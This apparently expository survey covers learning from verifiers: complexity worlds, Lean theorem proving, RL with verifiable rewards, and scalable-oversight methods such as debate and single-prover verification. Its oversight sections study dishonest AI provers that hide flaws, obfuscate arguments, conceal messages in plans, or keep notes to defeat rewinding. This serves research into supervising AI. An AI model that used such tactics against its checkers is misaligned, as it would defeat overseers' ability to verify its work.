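Hirahara and Nanashima proved that NP is hard on average exactly when the task is hard on average for σ = ℓ^(1−o(1)), where the exponent is just below 1. One-way functions exist exactly when the task is hard on average for σ = C · ℓ, where C is a sufficiently large constant. Pessiland is therefore possible only if the task changes from hard to easy in the narrow range between these two values of σ.

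They take the small gap as an intuitive sign that Pessiland is very unlikely to exist, but closing the gap may still be hard. Their NP-hardness proof goes through an intermediate problem, and the factor it achieves for that problem is already nearly the best possible unless NP lies in coAM, which most theorists think it doesn't. A similar obstacle applies to any proof in which all the questions put to an inverter are fixed in advance. Proofs in which later questions depend on earlier answers might avoid it.

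After releasing the paper in April 2026, Hirahara and Nanashima found a flaw in one of its lemmas. Their June revision recovers the main result with a different proof and a slightly weaker factor. It still describes the existence of Pessiland as an open question, and nobody appears to have ruled it out since.

### Finding the formulas that a given solver misses

Grouse's task is easier if he only needs to defeat one particular opponent. *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) gives an efficient procedure that takes any efficient solver for satisfiability and finds a formula the solver fails on, together with a satisfying assignment. The procedure works for infinitely many formula sizes, assuming only that P ≠ NP. An earlier method by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma found such formulas but not their solutions.

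The procedure uses A to search for A's failures. It writes the statement "some formula of size n has a satisfying assignment that A fails to find" as a logical formula and gives it to A. If A solves it, the answer contains a formula that A can't solve, along with its satisfying assignment.

If A doesn't solve the statement, the statement may be false, or it may be true and A has failed again. In the second case the statement is itself a formula that A can't solve, but the procedure still needs a solution for it, which it can get from a smaller failure. Suppose a brute-force search has found a tiny formula w, with solution a, that A can't solve. The pair (w, a) then proves the corresponding statement about formulas of that size. If A can't solve this statement either, the statement and its proof (w, a) form a larger solved example on which A fails. The procedure can repeat this step to reach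 larger sizes, and Bogdanov and colleagues adjust the statements so that each step produces an example of the size the next step needs.

They also built a generator that produces solved formulas on which every solver running within a fixed polynomial time limit fails. The generator takes longer than that limit, much as Grouse in Heuristica searches for a week to keep Gauss busy for a day. This is consistent with the impossibility of hard solved examples in Pessiland, because a solver with enough extra time could recover the generator's random bits.

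In principle, the procedure could find training data for a network. Retraining on the failures would create a new solver, which would also fail on some formulas as long as P ≠ NP. But the formulas have to encode the solver's entire computation. For a network that performs a billion multiplications per answer, a direct encoding would have more than a billion clauses, and the network would have to take that formula as input. The formulas also look nothing like random 3-SAT or any other distribution that people would normally choose as a target.

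### What the theorems leave open for real networks

The theorems about these worlds apply as instances grow without limit, but a real network handles inputs only up to some fixed size. Such theorems can have little bearing on inputs of that size. For example, the 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis beats brute force only at astronomically large sizes. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat CDCL, the method behind practical solvers such as CaDiCaL. He argues that people are getting most of the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography, and that few real-world problems still require P = NP itself.

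Impagliazzo also assumed that if an efficient algorithm exists, the people in that world know it. In reality, a fast solver may exist that nobody has found. A representative generator would then exist too, because it could be built from that solver, but nobody would know it either. People would have no solved examples, but training on a verifier might still find the solver. The lack of a known generator is therefore only weak evidence that such training will fail.

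In theory, one can search for the unknown solver directly. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their answers with the verifier. Its running time is within a constant factor of the best solver's, but for a solver 1,000 bits long that factor is around 2^1000. Training on a verifier is useful only if it searches far more efficiently than this.

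Computing budgets also matter, because people can spend much more time making a training example than they would want to spend answering a query. If a solver takes an hour per instance, 1,000 machines can label a million instances in about six weeks. A network that learned to solve each instance in a second would be 3,600 times faster, a difference that polynomial-time theory does not capture.

Even if no one-way function exists, a solver made by inverting a generator may be much slower than the generator. If the generator takes n² steps and the inverter takes n^10, then at n = 1,000 the generator needs a million steps and the inverter 10^30, so the examples would be hard in practice. Known results limit where such gaps can come from. *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (Alman, Huang and Yeo, 2025) proves that, without one-way functions, many popular problems presumed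 to be moderately hard become easy on average. One is k-SUM, the task of finding k numbers in a list that add up to zero. *Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography (and How We Might Fix It)* (Nogler, Sheffield and Xi, 2026) describes this as a possible barrier to building cryptography on moderate hardness alone.

A trained network's weights store the results of earlier computation. Theorists model this as non-uniform advice, which is extra information that may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. If training takes polynomial time, the advice makes no difference, because training and network together form an ordinary efficient algorithm. But developers may use far more than polynomial time to train a network for a single input size, and then a hardness assumption has to hold even against algorithms with advice. The generator could also be a trained network, and Pessiland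 doesn't guarantee an inverter for functions that depend on arbitrary advice.

Precomputation has already made individual discrete logarithms much faster to find. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues reported that after a week of computation for one 512-bit prime, they could find any discrete logarithm modulo that prime in about a minute.

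## Formal theorem proving, where a checker replaces solved examples

When nobody can generate solved examples, people may still have plenty of unsolved problems and a verifier to check attempts at them. Researchers have made the most progress in training with a verifier in mathematics, using proofs written in a formal language. Most of this work uses Lean, in which a proof is a kind of program. A small piece of software called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, so anyone can test any attempt.

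Human-written Lean proofs are scarce. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Mathlib, Lean's shared library, as covering much of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial amount of graduate material. Adding more is slow because a formal proof has to spell out steps that human readers fill in for themselves. In December 2020, Peter Scholze challenged others to formalize a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, and Johan Commelin's team took about a year and a half to do it.

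### Finding proofs to train on

The usual training loop, expert iteration, starts with a model that can already write some valid Lean:

1. Collect many formal statements without proofs, and let the model attempt each one several times.
2. Run the checker on every attempt and keep the proofs it accepts.
3. Train the model on the accepted proofs, each paired with its statement.
4. Repeat with the improved model, adding harder statements as the old ones become easy.

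The first two steps produce solved examples by using the model to search for solutions. Reinforcement learning does much the same in smaller increments. After each batch of attempts, it makes the accepted ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

*Prover Agent* (2025) traces expert iteration in formal mathematics to a 2023 paper by Stanislas Polu and colleagues, whose method needed no human proofs of the training statements. With the same amount of computation, combining search with training proved more statements than search alone. Training also moved from easy statements to harder ones without a set schedule, because the model learned from the easy statements it proved first.

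Statements are much easier to get than proofs. Goedel-Prover, a later system, trained models to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean and collected 1.64 million statements. Translation errors do less damage than wrong labels would, because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a correct proof of that statement.

The same loop can improve existing proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a model that learned to shorten a collection of 145,000 proofs without anyone having to write short proofs by hand. In each round, the model wrote four candidates per proof, and a program used Lean to pick the shortest correct one. The model then trained on the selected candidates that were at least 20% shorter than the original.

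Expert iteration tends to have diminishing returns. In *OptProver* (2026), the first round brought the largest gain and later rounds added less and less. A proof enters the training data only if the current model can find it, so the remaining statements are those it almost never proves.

### The arithmetic of rare success

Suppose each attempt at a statement succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

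1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.001 and k = 64, this is about 6%.

| Success probability p | At least one success in 64 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 47% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.001% | 0.064% | 9.5% |

Even 6% is useful if there are many statements. With a million statements at p = 0.001, one round of 64 attempts each would prove about 62,000 of them, and training on those proofs would raise p for the rest.

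Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain what happens when every attempt fails. A popular training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one the weight

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets a weight of about 7.9, and each failure gets about −0.13. The update therefore strongly favours the successful attempt. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

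A guessed pair of messages collides under SHA-256 with probability p of about 2^−256, so in practice every group of attempts fails. Using a formal language doesn't help. Lean would accept a short proof by the pigeonhole principle that collisions exist, but that proof wouldn't contain a colliding pair.

### Ways to raise the odds

One remedy is to divide the problem. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds once in ten billion tries. If someone divides the proof into ten lemmas, the checker can test each one separately, and proving all ten should take about 100 attempts. The hard part is then finding lemmas that are true and together imply the theorem.

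A curriculum spreads the difficulty over many problems instead. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long problems. The model masters the short ones first, which makes success on slightly longer ones more likely. But if problems of the next length are much harder, the reward stays near zero for a long time before it suddenly rises.

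Partial credit can help the model across such a gap. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, points out that a pass/fail reward shows that a program failed, but not where or why. But a program usually has to pass many tests, so a trainer can reward the fraction it passes.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a new text format and new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions before. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, failed on all 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. They then compared three ways of training it:

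- With a reward only for passing every test, it made no progress.
- With a reward for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
- When they used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then shot up to nearly 100%.

Each step sampled 768 programs. A success rate of one in 10,000 would yield about one complete success every 13 steps, while a rate of 0.5% would yield about four per step. The warm-up only had to make successes less rare, not teach the model to solve the puzzles reliably.

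Lean has no equally natural score for a half-finished proof. It reports where an attempt fails, which helps a model repair it, but a long series of valid steps may not lead to a complete proof.

A model can also pose its own problems. In 2025, Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced a model that both proposes conjectures and tries to prove them. They trained it to propose new conjectures using ones it had only just managed to prove, so that the problems got harder as it got better at proving.

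### Statements that may be false

A false statement has no proof, so proving is not a total search problem. A prover cannot tell from failed attempts whether a statement is false or merely difficult, so many systems try to prove both the statement and its negation. A proof of either one is a solved example, so a problem that became false when it was mistranslated can still contribute to training.

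Being able to submit disproofs also matters in research, where a conjecture may be false. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of numbers has a different sum. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1931 that if n positive whole numbers have this property, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra disproved this in 2026. For any fraction, however small, there is a set with this property whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

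Trying to prove both a statement and its negation doesn't guarantee that either can be proved. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a statement may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof. A proof may also exist but be too long to write down, as seems to be the case for large unsatisfiable formulas near the 3-SAT threshold.

A proof is also only as useful as the formal statement it proves. The prover in *h1* (2026) solved eight problems from a public collection of formal conjectures, two of them only after its developers had corrected the statements. An earlier agent disproved an Erdős conjecture under one definition of "density" and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Liu reports that OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added force came with a Lean certificate of about 230,000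 lines, but that critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the original problem.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first system to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its developers started with about one million problems in ordinary language, ranging from middle school to olympiad level, and used a version of the language model Gemini to translate them into Lean. AlphaProof eventually trained on about 80 million formal problems.

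For each problem, it searched for a proof or a disproof. Its network proposed next steps, Lean applied them and returned what was left to prove, and the search continued from the most promising positions. The method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Each verified proof became training data for the network.

When ordinary search couldn't solve a problem, AlphaProof generated many variants of it, such as special cases and simplified versions, and ran the whole training loop on just the problem and its variants. Proofs of the easier variants improved the network until it could prove the original. This test-time reinforcement learning raises p for a single problem and needs no solved example of it.

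Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed up to three days for a problem, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. The result shows that the loop can go far beyond the available human proofs, but not that it can do so with little compute.

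Later systems did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

General-purpose models have since overtaken at least one specialized prover. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested them on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or refuted 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind prover, had resolved 9% of the same conjectures at a similar cost. Many of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

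### Open problems in 2026

Announcements of solved problems are hard to interpret because developers rarely reveal how many problems they tried or how much help people gave. Even a published success rate can be misleading. Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems produced 13 results, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that these include solutions the AI found in existing papers. According to Liu, the system solved four open problems by itself.

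Adamczewski and Bloom therefore designed a controlled test. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and no human guidance, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution, and four other models resolved none.

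They also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought its total to five:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets with distinct sums (no. 1) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable (no. 74) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums (no. 126) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
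| Trees in graphs with many links (no. 548) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates in graph theory (no. 571) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A model with a one-in-three chance of proving a conjecture on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. GPT-6 Astra made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, or about three each, so it may have been able to prove a few of them with more attempts.

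In other projects, people did more of the work, or different parts of it:

| Result | What people contributed |
| --- | --- |
| Seven theorems from two research papers, in LeanMarathon | The papers and the exact statements to prove |
| The Brascamp–Lieb theorem, with Numina-Lean-Agent | Two experts collaborated with the agent |
| A theorem in mathematical physics, in the VML project | One mathematician gave guidance over ten days |
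| The Riemann hypothesis, with Claude | Levent Alpöge worked with the model |

*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that its agents divided the two papers into 258 lemmas and theorems and proved every one in Lean. Formalizing a proof in this way is easier than finding one, because the paper already supplies most of the argument. AI had also helped find the original proofs, and had found one on its own.

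The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, came out on November 20, 2026. Liu reports that Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. Few people could read a proof that long, let alone write it as a training example, but Lean can check it.

### New abilities or better odds

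The loop can only reinforce attempts the model already makes, so researchers disagree about whether it teaches anything new. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

Most of these experiments use mathematics problems written in ordinary language and compare the model's final answer with a known one. They still depend on partly solved examples, because someone had to supply the answers, though not the reasoning.

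Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
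| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the original model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Training on solutions written by a stronger model instead extended the range. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

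Some correct AIME answers may be lucky guesses, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues inspected the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Their programming experiments, in which guessing is nearly impossible, showed the same pattern. Lean avoids this problem because a correct answer without a valid proof fails.

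Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the losses are concentrated on problems the original model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but a training group of eight attempts contains a success only 8% of the time. Without a success, nothing protects the rare solution while training on other problems changes the model. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on such problems, which improved both pass@1 and performance over many attempts compared with ordinary training.

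Some reported losses are tiny. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that training made essentially no new problems solvable, based partly on a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so this is a drop of one problem.

Other evidence also supports the sharpening view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a single example produced most of the gain from a full dataset, and others in which meaningless rewards produced much of it. Such rewards are very unlikely to have taught the models new mathematics.

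Longer training has had more mixed results. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the success rate over many attempts fell sharply during the first 160 steps and then slowly rose. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model for thousands of steps, and its pass@1024 instead rose early on and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which prolonged training enabled a model to solve puzzles it previously could not.

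The Manufactoria experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can acquire a new ability this way, since the success rate went from zero in 128 attempts per puzzle to nearly 100%. But the training needed partial credit, and the experiment covers only one family of puzzles. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But in each of three rounds they also gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability. Their result therefore shows how much a few solved examples can add, and can't be credited to the verifier alone.

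Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds about 60% of the time without having learned any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts this as a new capability if the model previously failed even after exhaustive sampling.

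The theory of coverage replaces this yes-or-no question with a measure of how much probability the original model gives to good answers. If the original model produces a correct proof with probability p, a perfect model does so 1/p times as often. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved, for a simplified class of models, that poor coverage puts a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm that can use the original model only by sampling from it, even if the algorithm needs few rewards. Under extra assumptions, exploring an answer step by step makes the running time depend on the coverage of individual steps, much as dividing a proof into lemmas does.

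In theorem proving, raising the probability p that an attempt succeeds from 0.001 to 0.1 is useful because it cuts the average number of attempts needed from 1,000 to 10. But the checker is also available after training, so a user can sample thousands of attempts and keep whichever one passes. For that user, a model that has become more reliable on easy theorems but lost its rare successes on hard ones may be worse than the original.

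### The "verifier's law"

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei generalizes from successes like these to a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei argues that training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the verifier can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

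Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But researchers tend to build benchmarks from tasks that seem within reach. A benchmark of SHA-256 collisions would be easy to grade but useless, because every model would score zero. We can therefore infer little from this record about tasks with a perfect verifier and a negligible p.

Whether the law holds depends on what "possible to solve" means. If it means only that a solution exists, finding SHA-256 collisions is a counterexample, as far as anyone knows. If it means that an efficient method exists, the law is more likely to be true but less useful, because nobody can tell in advance which tasks qualify.

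Zhao's classification of tasks by the quality of their feedback has a similar weakness. Zhao expects predictable progress from larger models at the top level, which contains tasks whose outputs a program can check immediately and with certainty. That level includes finding hash collisions as well as writing formal proofs, even though Zhao acknowledges elsewhere that cryptographic functions can be unlearnable.

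Partial credit is easy to define for hash collisions, but a model can't learn from it. A trainer could rank pairs of messages by the number of matching bits in their hashes. Two random 256-bit hashes match in 128 places on average, and the best of a million random pairs would match in about 166. But if SHA-256 behaves like a random function, that pair scored well by luck, and changing either message would give a hash that matches no better than a random one.

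A curriculum fails for the same reason. Finding two messages whose hashes agree in the first 20 bits takes about a million random guesses, so a model would earn some rewards. Each further bit doubles the number of guesses, and if there is no pattern to learn, training on the 20-bit cases won't reduce it. In mathematics, by contrast, a lemma or technique from an easy theorem often helps with a harder one. Versions of SHA-256 with fewer steps lie in between, since researchers have extended attacks on them a few steps at a time.

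## Long documents and research advice, where people are the verifier

A program can check a Lean proof or a hash collision quickly and without mistakes, but it can't reliably decide whether a 300-page contract protects the client or whether a research group should follow a piece of advice. Lawyers and researchers can write some example answers for supervised training, but too few, and none for tasks beyond their ability. They can also judge a model's attempts, but their judgements are expensive and sometimes wrong. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on such tasks, usually with help from other AI systems.

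### How checking fails

The main obstacle to checking a contract is cost. If a contract has 1,000 clauses and a lawyer needs three minutes for each, one training label takes 50 hours of work. Hiring more lawyers would produce labels faster, but advice to spend two years on a research project may take two years to prove right or wrong, regardless of the budget.

Human judgements are also noisy. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine is right 98% of the time. But the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges. If a persuasive but wrong argument fools most reviewers, adding more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely.

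For some tasks, people don't agree on what a good answer is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) distinguishes missing information from real ambiguity. A contract may depend on wishes the client hasn't mentioned, and a model can ask about them. The paper classes open-ended advice as unverifiable because no amount of extra information would single out one correct answer.

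Majumdar concludes that such tasks have a permanent limit on reliability, but this limit is on how well a model can predict one particular answer. If the target is picked at random from eight equally good pieces of advice, three bits of uncertainty remain even for a model that always gives good advice. Majumdar avoids this problem for code by treating all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. Doing the same for advice would require people to first agree on which answers are equivalent.

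### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Many people believe that it generally is, and cite P ≠ NP in support, but Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. This is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops will do, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

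The writer can choose an easy program, while the checker has to handle any program it is given. Planting has the same asymmetry. One commenter's example is a product of two primes, which anyone can make by multiplying but nobody knows how to recognize efficiently without the factors.

If the writer provides the factors, checking is easy again. Several commenters therefore say verification should mean checking an answer together with a proof or explanation. A customer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

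Wentworth answers that the difficulty comes from adversaries, who may produce work that looks obviously right but isn't. He argues that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Another commenter replies that a second AI system can point out the errors. In the Underhanded C Contest, for instance, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and laypeople can usually recognize the trick once someone explains it.

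This reply works for flaws that the second system finds and reports, but it doesn't show that no flaws remain. A flaw can serve as a short certificate that a plan is bad, but there may be no short certificate that a plan is good, just as nobody knows a short certificate of unsatisfiability for a typical unsatisfiable formula. One commenter similarly argues that a person shown a harmless plan can't easily confirm that it contains no hidden messages.

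### Debate and the class PSPACE

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides which one wins. They compared this with other training methods by replacing the person with a polynomial-time program H and giving the AI systems unlimited computing power:

| What H does | The answer is "yes" if | Complexity class | Training method |
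| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers question q directly | H(q) = 1 | P | Supervised learning |
| Checks a proposed solution x | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Hears x and one reply y | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Two-round game |
| Judges a debate of polynomial length | The first debater can win whatever the second says | PSPACE | Game with many rounds |

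PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes up to a very large number. Take a small case, in which Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25:

1. Alice has to split her total between the numbers up to 50 and those from 51 to 100. She says 15 and 11. The true counts are 15 and 10, so Bob points to the upper half.
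2. Alice splits the 11 into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100. The second count should be 4, so Bob points to that range.
3. They continue until the range is down to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

This takes at most seven splits. For numbers up to 2^n it takes about n splits, while counting the primes directly takes exponential time with the best methods Irving and colleagues cite. Alice can't win by lying, because if her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too.

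For ordinary questions, debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. In their one experiment, the judge was a program trying to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. But neither agent could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater can mislead the judge about what a contract says unless the judge looks up the passage.

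### Labels that go beyond P

The first row of the table understates what a model can learn from labels. Irving and colleagues reason that a model trained on H's answers can't do better than H, except by correcting H's random errors. But people who can't factor large numbers can still generate large numbers labeled with their factors, by multiplying primes or running Kalai's algorithm. They can also generate solved examples for discrete logarithms and for short vectors of random matrices. If these total problems are hard, the labels contain answers that no efficient program could have computed from the instances alone.

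In the analogy, the learner has unlimited computing power, so supervised training can teach it to solve problems outside P if someone can generate the pairs of problems and solutions. Real training has limited time, but that limit applies to every other row too.

People can insert a known flaw into a contract, even though nobody knows how to generate a contract that is sure to be good. Leike (2023) recommends inserting flaws as a way to test oversight methods in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person or an AI system takes a real answer and introduces a subtle flaw. Evaluators then see either the original or the altered version, with or without an AI assistant, and try to find the flaw. In an experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they had critiques written by a model.

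Planted flaws, like planted formulas, can be distinguishable from natural ones. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant might detect that someone had altered the text but not understand what was wrong with it. Flaws that people introduce may also be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. Leike suggests having a model as strong as the assistant introduce the flaws instead, but concedes that they might still look unnatural.

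### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. Its main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step.

For a computation with s logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With about a million operations, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob chose and three give its two inputs and its output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem that debates of polynomial length can decide.

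The saving depends on Bob finding the error. Researchers have found that a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never misjudges a step, which is reasonable for a logical operation but less so for a question such as whether a clause is fair to both parties.

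### Checking a single prover

Debate also needs a second system that is as capable as the first and argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without it. They treat the task as a long computation that sometimes asks a person a question, such as whether two clauses conflict. One untrusted AI system, the prover, carries out the computation and has to convince a verifier that its result is right:

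1. The prover lists every question in the computation and the answer that it says a person would give.
2. It combines the whole list into one short hash and sends this to the verifier. The prover can't change an entry afterwards without finding a hash collision.
3. It gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, when run with the listed answers, produces the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε of the questions at random and puts them to a person. If any answer differs from the prover's list, the verifier rejects the result.

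The method requires the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a share ε of the answers never changes the result. If the claimed result is false, more than a share ε of the listed answers must then be wrong. The chance that a random sample misses all of them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%.

With ε = 2%, a person answers 100 questions, whether the computation contains 10,000 or ten million. Three independent checks, 300 questions in all, reduce the chance of missing the wrong answers to about 0.25%.

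Some such condition is unavoidable, since Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the result can depend on any single answer, the verifier has to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues' main example, a contract, runs into this barrier. They call a contract correct only if every passage in it is correct, so one bad clause among 1,000 makes the whole contract incorrect. The share ε must therefore be below 1/1,000, and the method would need more than 2,000 questions to check 1,000 clauses.

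Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This corrects scattered human errors but doesn't stop a dishonest prover from concentrating its false answers on one clause. If the computation queries each clause three times, two false answers among 3,000 are enough to change the result, an even smaller share than one in 1,000.

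A looser standard can be robust. If 97% of a contract's clauses are judged acceptable and the standard requires at least 90%, changing the judgment on 7% of the clauses doesn't change the result. But a client may care most about a single clause that makes the whole contract worthless.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with people's ability to rewind an AI system that runs on their own machines. The verifier can save the prover's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The prover can't adapt its second answer to the first question because it has no memory of that question. This fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

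In a test on artificial computations with up to 67 million questions, a program that recognizes digits from six pixels stood in for the person, and the verifier asked it a median of about 76 questions. The method saved computing time only above about seven million questions, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long as running the computation directly. If the task were robust, the saving in human judgements would matter at much smaller sizes.

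Both methods require someone to write down the computation in advance, even if running it is impractical. This might be possible for a contract, by listing the questions to ask about each clause and how to combine the answers. Nobody has such a procedure for judging whether a research idea is promising. Chen and colleagues list verifying tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem.

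### What wrong verdicts cost

The theorems about debate mostly concern players who already know how to win. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask how the debaters would learn to give correct answers. They also doubt that AI systems will outperform people by solving worst-case problems in PSPACE, and think a system's advantage is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world.

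In their model, each round begins with a new question. One debater, the Proposer, suggests a yes/no answer and argues for it. The other, the Responder, argues against it, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. They learn only the verdict, never the true answer. The aim is to minimize the Proposer's wrong answers.

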